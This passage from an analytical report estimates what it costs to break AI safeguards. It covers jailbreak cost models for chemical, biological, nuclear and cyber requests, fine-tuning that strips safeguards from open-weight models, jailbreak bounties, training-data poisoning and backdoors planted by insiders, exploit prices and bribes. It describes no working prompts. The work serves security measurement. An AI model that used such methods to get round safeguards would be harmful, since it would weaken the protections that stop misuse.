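- The number of attempts per combination. The attacker tries each one eight times and carries on to 103 only if at least half of those attempts work. A test of 103 attempts would wrongly accept a combination that works exactly 75% of the time in one case out of 20, and would recognise one that works 85% of the time in four cases out of five.
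- The number of combinations the attacker expects to go through before one passes both tests.
- An adjustment for duplicates, which raises the price if the successful combinations are mostly variations on one idea.

Suppose an attempt costs two cents and one combination in ten passes the first test. The attacker then makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination on average, which costs 35 cents. If one combination in 50 is a universal jailbreak, finding one costs $17.50 on average. If the successful combinations overlap so much that the adjustment is 2, the estimate becomes $35. With the same adjustment, an attacker who skipped the first test and ran all 103 attempts on every combination would pay about $206.

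Adjusting for duplicates is hard to justify for this attacker. If one in 50 combinations works, someone who draws them at random will find a working one after about 50 draws, whether or not the working ones resemble each other. The resemblance matters more to the developer, who could block them all with one repair.

The modelled costs are as follows.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
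|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The simple average and the modelled costs give the same answer about which model is easier to break, but different answers about where a single model is weakest, which a developer would need to know to decide what to fix first. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a simple average of $24 for Grok's cyber domain and calls it the model's weakest. In the modelled costs, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed.

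The $58 buys a jailbreak of Grok that works in at least one of the domains tested. Most of the jailbreaks found at random worked in only one domain, and none was universal for biology, so the results don't support the announcement's claim that $58 is enough to obtain harmful information in every domain tested.

These prices all assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues present the prices as relative measures of difficulty for anyone without those tools. The prices leave out the work of collecting the techniques and building the automatic graders, and the risk of losing an account. They also leave out checking whether the model's answers are correct, which Timm and colleagues did not test directly. The announcement says the figures are "not a price anyone would pay on a market", unlike the rewards some labs offer for jailbreaks.

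### What "over $14,200" means

The cost floor comes from a standard rule for experiments with no successes. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of the whole pool do. An attacker drawing from that pool would then need to try at least 333 combinations on average, at an estimated cost of $14,200.

This is a floor on average spending. If exactly 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, attackers would need about 333 tries on average, but about 63% would succeed sooner, because a few very unlucky attackers raise the average. It is also unclear why the floor is the same for every model when providers charge different prices, and why Timm and colleagues give the same figure for an attacker who skips the first test. By their formula, an attacker who drops almost every combination after eight attempts should pay about a thirteenth as much as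 one who makes 103 attempts on each, which would put the floor for the cheaper attack nearer to $1,100.

Grading errors could also matter, particularly in biology. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic graders against human labels for 600 responses and found that the graders missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't have been entirely even, since the expert's combinations produced ten universal biological jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3. But grading errors may explain some of Grok 4.5 and Gemini's apparent resistance to biological jailbreaks.

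The most important restriction is that every combination of attacks is static, meaning the attacker fixes it in advance and doesn't adjust it based on the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search against a live model because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can work especially well against the strongest models, where static ones stop making progress. The $14,200 is therefore a lower bound only for an attacker who draws at random from this pool, and breaking the model another way could cost less.

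The expert's results show how much the way of searching matters, even within the same pool.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Average number tried before one works, random | Average number tried before one works, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 16 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 56 | 2.2 |

The expert mostly used a few techniques that tend to work, while the random search also included many that had no effect or weakened the attack. Both approaches had their highest success rates on the same models and domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. The expert had already found these techniques, so the dollar figures don't include what Yee calls the cost of discovery. The expert also didn't tailor the combinations to any one model, so a more focused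 search would probably have done even better.

None of the expert's 500 combinations was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This result covers only static attacks, but it is better evidence of the models' strength than the random search because, as Kaur notes, the same person using the same methods succeeded most of the time on one model and nearly half the time on another.

### Which settings change the price

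Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs under different assumptions. The number of attempts in the first test had the largest effect. These are the median costs across the five domains.

| Attempts in the first test | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | $925 | $3,300 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 |
| 8 (used for the main results) | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

A short first test saves money because the attacker quickly drops combinations that don't work. Requiring a higher score to pass this test also lowers the cost. For Grok, the cost falls from $313 to $120 as the pass mark rises from 10% to 70%.

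How certain the attacker wants to be matters about as much. The second test needs 21 to 441 attempts, depending on the precision required, and the price rises roughly in proportion. A real attacker with only a handful of questions might skip this test. But changing how the calculation treats combinations of middling reliability made almost no difference.

Raising the share of requests on which a universal jailbreak must work from 60% to 90% lowers the estimated cost, even though better jailbreaks should be harder to find. The stricter test needs fewer attempts, which saves more than the longer search adds. A good part of the cost evidently comes from making sure that a jailbreak is reliable.

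Under every setting, Grok was the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, with Claude and GPT tied as the most expensive. This consistency is reassuring, but the test is fairly easy to pass because the order has only three places and the gaps between them are large. Two models whose costs differed by 20% could easily change places under different settings.

### Ratings of newer models

By November 2026, Google and OpenAI had newer models than those FAR.AI tested. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, covers 54 models for chemical and biological misuse and reports the chance that a single attempt breaks each one. The chance is 5.7% for chemical requests and 6.2% for biological requests for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical requests for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

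At these rates, if every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, getting help with chemical weapons would take about 18 attempts on average with Gemini and about 71 with GPT. The rates are useful for comparing the models, but they can't extend FAR.AI's dollar figures to the newer models, because the tracker gives no price per attempt and one success is much less than a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of requests.

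The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, has proposed rating individual jailbreaks by how much capability they give the user, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares this system to the standard severity scores for software flaws. Ease of deployment is close to what Yee called the cost of running an attack once someone else has discovered it. The other two criteria concern what the attacker gains, which FAR.AI's price does not measure.

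### Fine-tuning steps for open-weight models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train the safeguards away instead of using jailbreaks, with no provider to monitor them or close their account. Researchers usually measure resistance to this attack by how many fine-tuning steps (updates of the weights) it takes to restore the dangerous ability.

Measured in retraining steps, defenses have improved a lot. Ordinary refusal training fails after a few steps. TAR, which trains a model to resist retraining, withstood hundreds of steps on a model with 8 billion parameters. In 2025, Deep Ignorance, which filters dangerous material out of the pre-training data, withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens on models with about 7 billion parameters. Deep Ignorance changes the training itself, so its step count measures the effect of a change to the alignment pipeline.

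The price remains low. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or nine GPU-hours at the efficiency assumed earlier. That costs $22 at $2.50 an hour, and perhaps $200 with realistic inefficiencies. If 10,000 steps cost $200, a few hundred cost less than $20. Raising the number of steps an attack needs from hundreds to 10,000 would therefore deter few people who could run the training.

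Steps are also an awkward unit because one step can process a few thousand tokens or a few million, so two studies that both report 1,000 steps may have done very different amounts of training. The same step takes about ten times as much compute on a model ten times the size. Larger models may need fewer steps, because they tend to learn more from each example, but nobody seems to know whether they do. Researchers also usually use a benchmark to decide whether the dangerous ability has returned, and a benchmark is only a rough measure of the ability to cause harm.

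A price in dollars would also need a date. If computing gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, removing a safeguard has to cost about $27,000 today for it to still cost $10,000 in three years. If better training methods bring the yearly improvement to 4.2 times, removal has to cost about $740,000 today. *Token Buncher* implies a ceiling on the price, which is the cost of training a comparable model from scratch. For a small model, that ceiling is also falling quickly.

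### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models, though the team still broke every system it tested. Jailbreaks took 5 hours to find for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

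The institute defines "universal" differently from FAR.AI. Davies describes a method that reliably produces accurate information and lets a user carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. This is closer to what a serious attacker would want than a high success rate on separate questions.

If an expert's time is worth $200 an hour, 10 minutes costs about $33 and 7 hours costs $1,400. These are upper bounds for someone with the same skills and access, and they leave out the years it took to acquire those skills. But hours have an advantage over compute for tracking defences, because they include the thinking that goes into an attack.

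The rise to 7 hours may understate how much the defences improved. Davies notes that attackers became more sophisticated as defences got stronger, so the team that took 7 hours was probably more skilled than the team that took 10 minutes. He attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

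Seven hours at $200 an hour is $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,200. The two figures come from different models, so the comparison doesn't show that the floor is wrong for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But the institute's experts can change their approach after each refusal, and FAR.AI's modelled attacker can't. That attacker could spend $14,000 and fail to break a model that a skilled person could break in less than a day.

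## Market prices: bounties, exploit sales and bribes

A lab can offer to buy an attack and see whether anyone sells, instead of estimating what the attack would cost. Schechter proposed measuring software security this way, and AI labs now offer rewards for jailbreaks on broadly similar terms. The method is much harder to apply to training.

### Finding the price with a reward

Suppose a firm offers $5,000 for the first working attack on a product, and a tester sells it one. A criminal could presumably have bought the same attack for the same sum, so the cost to break the product is at most $5,000. A firm can make this offer for a competitor's product as well as its own, without asking permission.

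A lower bound takes longer to establish. The firm offers a fixed reward for every new flaw in its own product, repairs each one testers report, and keeps the offer open until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would profit from reporting it. If nobody does, Schechter argued, the firm can claim that breaking its product costs at least as much as the reward. If the reward is higher than the price of an attack on a competitor's product, the firm has shown that its own is more secure, at least until the competitor repairs the flaw.

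If the reward is too high, the firm pays more than testers would have accepted. Schechter proposed starting with a low reward and raising it over time. The tester who can find a flaw most cheaply can't wait for the reward to rise much above the next tester's cost, because the next tester would then claim it first. The most recent prices paid are therefore an estimate of the cost to break.

Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, treats this as an auction in which the reward returns to its starting value after each report. If it starts at *R*<sub>0</sub> and rises at a rate *r*, and testers report *v* flaws over a period *t*, the firm should budget for

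*vR*<sub>0</sub> + *rt*

A lab that starts its bounty at $10,000, raises it by $1,000 a week and resets it after each report would pay at most $204,000 for ten reports in two years. With a fixed bounty of $50,000, the same ten reports would cost $500,000.

Schechter's example of a lower bound was the reward of up to $200,000 that the security company RSA offered to anyone who could break the keys used in its encryption. The conditions were close to ideal because anyone could legally try on their own computer, as often as they liked, and a correct answer was easy to check. In other settings, the bound assumes that enough skilled people know about the offer, trust the firm to pay, may legally try, and can't earn more by selling to someone else.

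Testers must also expect the reward to cover the cost of failed searches. Ozment points out that they pay for every search, but only the first to report a flaw gets the reward. Suppose a search costs $6,000 and the reward is $25,000. A tester who expects four equally good rivals has a one in five chance of winning, which is worth $5,000 on average. That is less than the search costs, so the tester may well stay away. If everyone reasons like this, the reward goes unclaimed even though the cost to break is only $6,000.

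### What labs have offered for jailbreaks

The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

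By Schechter's reasoning, such a jailbreak cost at least $15,000. The hours participants spent are probably better evidence of the cost than the prize is. A $15,000 prize comes to at most $5 per hour, so most participants can't have taken part mainly for the money. At the $200 an hour assumed earlier for expert time, their effort would have cost $600,000. But many of them were probably not experts, and they spent only about 16 hours each.

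In February 2025, Anthropic opened an updated version to the public for a week, with eight questions. On the third day it offered $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions by any means. The 339 participants spent a combined 3,700 hours or so. On the sixth and seventh days, four of them got through every question, one with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. This doesn't refute the earlier lower bound, because the first version was stricter and refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

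A universal jailbreak might cost a criminal no more than $20,000 if they could attract the same volunteers, but if they had to hire them, they would have paid for all 3,700 hours, or $74,000 even at $20 an hour. Anthropic also notes that the demo was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader gave participants instant feedback on their answers, and nobody updated the classifiers during the week.

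These prices depend more on the classifiers than on the model's alignment training, so a lab's bounty mostly measures the cost of getting past a filter. In a separate test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% worked on the model alone and 4.4% worked with the updated classifiers in place.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a later version that testers attacked for more than 1,700 hours. In 198,000 attempts they found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak.

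Rewards have risen since the first bounty. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a system built around Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward and made the bounty a permanent private programme (OpenAI, 2026).

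| Bounty | Date | Top reward | What earns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first classifiers | results February 2025 | $15,000 | one jailbreak for ten questions |
| Anthropic, public demo | February 2025 | $20,000 | one jailbreak for eight questions |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | $25,000 | a verified universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 2025 | $25,000 | one prompt for ten biology and chemistry questions |
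| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $25,000 | one prompt for five biology questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | $50,000 | a universal jailbreak for a set biology challenge |

Outsiders can't easily use OpenAI's increase from $25,000 to $50,000 as a version of Schechter's rising reward, though the two look similar. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public may not learn whether anyone has claimed the money. The task has also changed from ten questions to five, so the two $25,000 offers were for different tasks.

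A reward can also go unclaimed while working attacks exist elsewhere. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 11 jailbreaks already in the company's catalogue worked on Claude Fable 5 within hours of its release. 0DIN runs a competing bounty business, so it has an interest in reporting a high count. Some of the jailbreaks may have worked on only a few requests, so the claim doesn't contradict FAR.AI's failure to find a universal one. Still, whoever held them had already paid to find them and could have used them on the new model for almost nothing.

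Testers and labs can also disagree about what counts as a success. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic rejected one researcher's claim to have bypassed Fable 5 after examining it. According to Anthropic, some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information that was already public. A tester who expects such a dispute will discount the reward. Ozment proposes that a trusted third party verify reports and hold the prize money. Outside contests may partly serve this purpose. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one with $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading companies' models.

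### Why training is harder to price

None of the jailbreak bounties covers poisoning or other tampering with training. OpenAI also launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), which pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn. It covers hijacked AI agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions, and excludes jailbreaks. Data poisoning isn't on its list either. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but that condition would be hard to meet for a backdoor in a trained model.

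Schechter's lower bound requires the firm to repair every reported flaw and see whether testers can find another, but removing a backdoor may mean retraining the model. OpenAI left model safety issues out of its first bounty in 2023 for a similar reason, explaining that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*).

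Slow repair also makes resale a bigger problem. Ozment notes that a tester can report a flaw, collect the reward and then sell the flaw to a criminal who will use it before the firm releases a fix. He suggests holding back part of the reward if anyone exploits the flaw in the meantime. The risk may last a few weeks for software, but for a backdoor it could last until the next model replaces the current one, and indefinitely for copies whose weights are public.

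The most serious obstacle is access, because someone outside the lab can't test an attack on the real pipeline without carrying it out. They would have to place poisoned text on the web, wait for the lab to collect it and train on it, and check the released model. Few people would spend a year on that for $50,000. The lab would learn almost nothing from an unclaimed reward because, by Kaur's reasoning, the reward would probably go unclaimed even if the system were weak.

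The attempt may also be illegal and could harm others. A tester who poisons a public dataset affects every developer who uses it, and the lab offering the reward can't give permission on behalf of the other developers. Bribing a contractor is a crime in many places, even if the briber means to report it afterwards.

The reward could even give people a reason to cause the damage. Ozment warns that an employee could plant flaws in a product and split the rewards with an outside tester. A contractor could easily do the same in training by adding nine poisoned examples to a dataset and giving the trigger to a friend, who would report the backdoor as a discovery. If the lab paid for every new backdoor, they could do it again. The lab might respond with staff audits or sting operations, which Ozment also suggests, but it would then be measuring its ability to catch dishonest employees as well as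 the difficulty of poisoning its data.

A lab could let testers attack a smaller copy of its pipeline instead. That would make the attempts legal and repeatable, and the lab could clean the data and retrain after each success. The price would apply only to the copy and would leave out the cost of getting access to the real pipeline.

### Exploits as a way into the lab

Access to computer systems has a market price. An attacker who can break into a lab's computers may be able to edit its training data or reward model, so the price of a suitable software exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) is part of the cost of one possible attack.

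The highest published prices are for phones. lucavauda lists offers from the exploit broker Crowdfense of up to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone, $5 million for Android, $3.5 million for the Safari browser and $3 million for Chrome. This is a second-hand list on a personal blog, and it records no completed sales. It is reasonable evidence that serious buyers will pay millions for secret flaws in well-defended products, but weaker evidence of what it costs to break into a lab, because an intruder could use a stolen password or an unpatched server instead.

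Such offers also test the assumption that testers can't earn more elsewhere. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* states that buyers who want flaws for attacks can outspend those who want to repair them. HackerOne runs bounties for other companies, so it has an interest in arguments about how bounties should work, but $7 million is clearly far more than most bounties pay. The article also describes a 2014 proposal by the security expert Dan Geer for the government to buy every vulnerability at six-figure prices. As Geer acknowledged, this works only if vulnerabilities are scarce. If testers can always find more, each purchase barely changes the cost of the next attack.

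OpenAI's bounty for ordinary security flaws is the closest thing to a reward for reaching its pipeline. OpenAI raised the top payment from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (*Security on the path to AGI*). *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a further change in November 2026. Critical flaws in core products now earn up to $30,000, exceptional ones up to $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. The midpoints of the payment ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

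A lab may pay a higher reward because flaws have become harder to find or because it now has more to lose, so the increase by itself isn't evidence that the system has become harder to break. Interpreting the reward also requires a record of who searched for flaws and what rewards they claimed.

Actual break-ins can cost far less than the top reward. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported in September 2026 that three researchers had combined two flaws to reach OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository. They spent under $3,000 on AI usage and received a $6,500 bounty. CBS News also covered the break-in in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), so the event is well supported, but the sums come from Kanchwala's newspaper report.

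If the researchers would have sold that access to a criminal for the same $6,500, then by Schechter's reasoning that amount is an upper bound on its price. But they might well have refused, or demanded much more to cover the legal risk. The access was also to one code repository, and nobody has shown that the researchers could have changed a model's training from there.

### Bribes

An attacker who bribes an employee may not need an exploit. Criminal cases are the most reliable source of bribe prices, though they cover only people who got caught. In 2020, US prosecutors charged a Russian man with offering a Tesla employee $1 million to install malicious software on the company's network. The employee reported the offer, and the man later pleaded guilty. In another case, prosecutors said a man had paid AT&T call-centre staff more than $1 million over five years, including $428,500 to one employee,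 to unlock phones and plant malicious software on the company's computers.

Accepted and refused bribes set different bounds on cost, as claimed and unclaimed rewards do. The AT&T payments are an upper bound on what it cost to corrupt those employees. The refused $1 million shows only that one Tesla employee would not take a bribe of that size, and a colleague might have accepted far less. A lab's cost to break depends on the smallest bribe that anyone with enough access would accept, and to measure that directly the lab would have to offer bribes to its own staff.

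Contractors may be cheaper to bribe than employees because they usually earn less and have weaker ties to the lab. In 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customer data. There seems to be no public price for bribing a rater to falsify preference labels, and a market price would not apply to insiders who tamper with training out of conviction.

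### How AI changes the prices

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple equation for what an attack is worth to a criminal:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The equation explains why criminals concentrate on popular software. Suppose each victim is worth $1. If a flaw in an application with 10 million users costs $1 million to find and exploit, the criminal makes a profit of $9 million. An application with 10,000 users is easier to attack, but not a thousand times easier. If attacking it costs $50,000, the criminal loses $40,000.

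If AI cuts both costs to a tenth, the small application becomes worth attacking, with a profit of $5,000, and there are many thousands of small applications. Carlini and colleagues point out that errors matter little here, because an AI that wastes 10% of its attempts on nonexistent flaws reduces the criminal's income by only about 10%. Similarly, a small developer or an obscure dataset may have been safe from training attacks because few people would use the poisoned model, and cheaper attacks weaken that protection.

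AI can also raise the profit per victim. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A language model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a standard search tool, with fewer false positives. It cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool. A model can also look for material that could be used for blackmail, which simple tools can't do well. A widely distributed backdoor could therefore be worth more than Herley's prices for hacked computers suggest.

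In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues judged that language models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. By 2026, AI had made some of this work very cheap. iGuRu's *Anthropic Opus created a working exploit with $2.283 in tokens* describes how Mohan Pedhapati used Claude Opus 4.6 to build an exploit for the older copy of Chrome's JavaScript engine inside the chat application Discord. Pedhapati was one of the researchers who later broke into OpenAI. lucavauda reports two results from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

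| What people did with AI | Spending on AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Found a 27-year-old flaw that can crash the OpenBSD operating system | under $20,000 for about 1,000 runs | lucavauda |
| Turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into a working exploit | under $2,000, in about a day | lucavauda |
| Built an exploit for the browser engine in Discord | $2,283, in about a week | iGuRu |
| Reached an internal OpenAI code repository | under $3,000 | Kanchwala |

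All four figures exclude the time of the people who set up and guided the work. The Mythos figures also come second-hand from a blog. The OpenBSD figure is the most useful for estimating an expected cost because it covers the whole search, including the runs that found nothing. lucavauda divides it by 1,000 to get $20, but that is the cost of one attempt, which may not find a flaw.

lucavauda compares these costs with the broker's prices and concludes that the gap between what an exploit costs and what it sells for has widened at the top of the market. The comparison is weaker than it looks. The broker pays millions for complete attacks on current phones and browsers through flaws that nobody else knows. The Linux exploit used a known flaw, and the Discord attack targeted out-of-date software. Neither shows that someone could now produce a $3 million Chrome exploit for $2,000.

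### How long a price lasts

The price of an attack can become outdated when a new model comes out. In a test on the Firefox browser that lucavauda cites, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. If both models made about the same number of attempts, and each attempt with Mythos Preview cost five times as much, a working exploit would still cost about one-eighteenth as much as before.

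Restricting access to the best models delays the drop in price, though perhaps not for long. lucavauda reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 24.4 on a test of exploit writing. Its successor, announced in August 2026, scored 54.4, while the leading closed models scored in the mid-seventies. Nobody can restrict access to a model this capable once its weights are public.

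If the cost of an attack halves every *h* months, a figure of *C* dollars falls to a chosen minimum *L* after

*t* = *h* × log₂(*C* / *L*)

months. Suppose a $50,000 reward has gone unclaimed, and a lab considers its system safe enough as long as an attack costs at least $10,000. The figure lasts about 28 months if costs halve every year, but only about nine months if they halve every four. A sudden eighteenfold drop would bring the cost below $3,000 at once. Publication of a working method could have the same effect.

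The cost of jailbreaking a finished model can keep falling for as long as people use it, but the cost of poisoning its training data stops changing once the lab has finished collecting the data. After that, nobody can add poison to that training run, however cheap the tools become. The figure can't be carried over to the next model, because attackers will have better tools by then and may already have placed their text on the web.

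## Expert ratings: security levels defined by the attacker's resources

The estimated price of an attack goes out of date quickly and usually leaves out access, skill and the risk of getting caught. Some fields instead rate a system by the attacker it can withstand, and describe that attacker by time, tools, skill and access.

### Minutes of attack on a safe

UL, a testing company formerly named Underwriters Laboratories, rates burglary-resistant safes in the United States. A TL-15 safe has withstood 15 minutes of attack with tools, and a TL-30 safe 30 minutes. The classes listed by UL (2009) go up to TXTL-60X6, which adds torches and explosives. The "X6" means testers attack all six sides, whereas a plain TL-30 rating covers only the door and front face.

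The retailer Safe and Vault Store describes the test as hard. The testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take the safe apart beforehand. In the 30-minute test they also get power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. They succeed if they open the door or cut a small opening through it. The retailer notes that a real burglary would take far longer, because the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe.

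The rating specifies who failed to open the safe, with what tools and for how long, but not what a burglary would cost. By Kaur's reasoning, a failure by well-informed testers is much stronger evidence that a safe is secure than a failure by people who might not have opened a weak safe either.

Bellevue University's *Is it time of Security Rating of Software and Systems?* proposed ratings of this kind for software. One difficulty is that the blueprints remove most of what Yee called the cost of discovery, so the 30 minutes mainly measure the effort of running the attack. That suits safes, because a burglar has to drill each one separately. In software, and probably in training, finding an attack often takes more effort than running it.

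### Adding up points for effort

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. Its evaluators give each attack an "attack potential" score by adding up points for five factors. The standard's manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), sets these ranges.

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 (a day or less) | 19 (more than six months) |
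| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (known to only a few people) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) | 10 (at least a month of access, or at least 100 samples) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several kinds of custom equipment) |

A total of 0 to 9 points is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. A developer chooses which level of attacker the product should resist, and the product fails if evaluators find a working attack that needs no more than that level. The result therefore depends on the easiest attack, as it does with Schechter's cost to break.

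The manual's worked example is a passcode of four different digits. There are 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without sequences such as 4-5-6-7. The terminal allows 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs about 42 hours on average. The manual gives this attack 1 point. But it also describes the attacker's access as easy, which should add a second point according to its own table. The 42 hours also exceed the one day that counts as easy. Moderate access would bring the total to 5. The attack is trivial under any of these readings, but its score depends heavily on the evaluator's judgment.

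Common Criteria acknowledges that the values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology, as smartcard evaluators have done. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, because repeating it may be easy once someone has published a script, and then adds the two scores. For training attacks, the separate scores are more useful than the total, because an attack that is hard to find but trivial to repeat threatens every lab, while one with the same total that is hard to repeat may threaten only one. GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure devices, calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" for connected devices and says the existing point scales don't really consider attacks with several parts.

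### Scoring a poisoned fine-tuning set

Suppose a contractor who writes example answers for a lab slips a few poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data. The first two columns below show how two reasonable evaluators might score the attack. The third shows the first evaluator's score after someone publishes a tool that automates most of the attack.

| Factor | First evaluator | Second evaluator | First evaluator, with a public tool |
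|---|---|---|---|
| Time | two months: 7 | two months: 7 | one month: 4 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the pipeline | shared under a non-disclosure agreement: 3 | limited to certain teams: 7 | shared under a non-disclosure agreement: 3 |
| Opportunity | under a month of access: 4 | a month or more: 10 | under a month of access: 4 |
| Equipment | rented GPUs: 0 | rented GPUs: 0 | rented GPUs: 0 |
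| Total | 20 (High) | 30 (Beyond High) | 14 (Moderate) |

The evaluators agree about the attacker's time, skill and equipment, but disagree about how closely the lab guards its pipeline and how long the contractor needs access to it. This disagreement is large enough to change whether the pipeline passes at the highest level.

The exercise shows other problems with the score. Seven of the first evaluator's 20 points are for knowledge and access that the contractor already has, so the attack is easier for the contractor than the total suggests. The score has no entry for the risk of prison, though the window of opportunity partly reflects the risk of detection. It also barely accounts for the number of staff, because several proficient people still score as "proficient" and a team of 50 can get the same points as a team of two.

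Waiting time is also hard to score. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web may wait seven months for a lab to train on it. If the wait counts as elapsed time, it adds 19 points, and an attack that took an afternoon's work is rated Moderate. The manual's definition refers to sustained effort, which suggests leaving the wait out, and a patient attacker probably wouldn't mind waiting much.

### RAND's attackers and the levels matched to them

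The best-known ratings for AI labs come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024). It sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC), which RAND defines as follows.

| Category | Staff | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person with some professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | hobbyist hackers |
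| OC2 | one broadly capable person | several weeks | up to $10,000 | professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | criminal groups, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 people from various professions | a year | up to $10 million | standard operations by leading state groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | the top priorities of the most capable states |

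OC3 also includes insiders, who have far less money and skill than a criminal group but already have access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes about the same investment, though some of the measures differ.

The budgets alone don't capture all the resources in the description. At the $200 an hour assumed earlier for expert time, 100 people working for a year would cost about $40 million, four times the OC4 budget. A state presumably pays its staff less, or pays them out of another budget. It also has infrastructure and legal cover that no private attacker could buy.

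Each category has a matching security level (SL), from SL1 to SL5, so an SL3 system, for example, should withstand OC3 attackers. The definitions are more hedged at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations.

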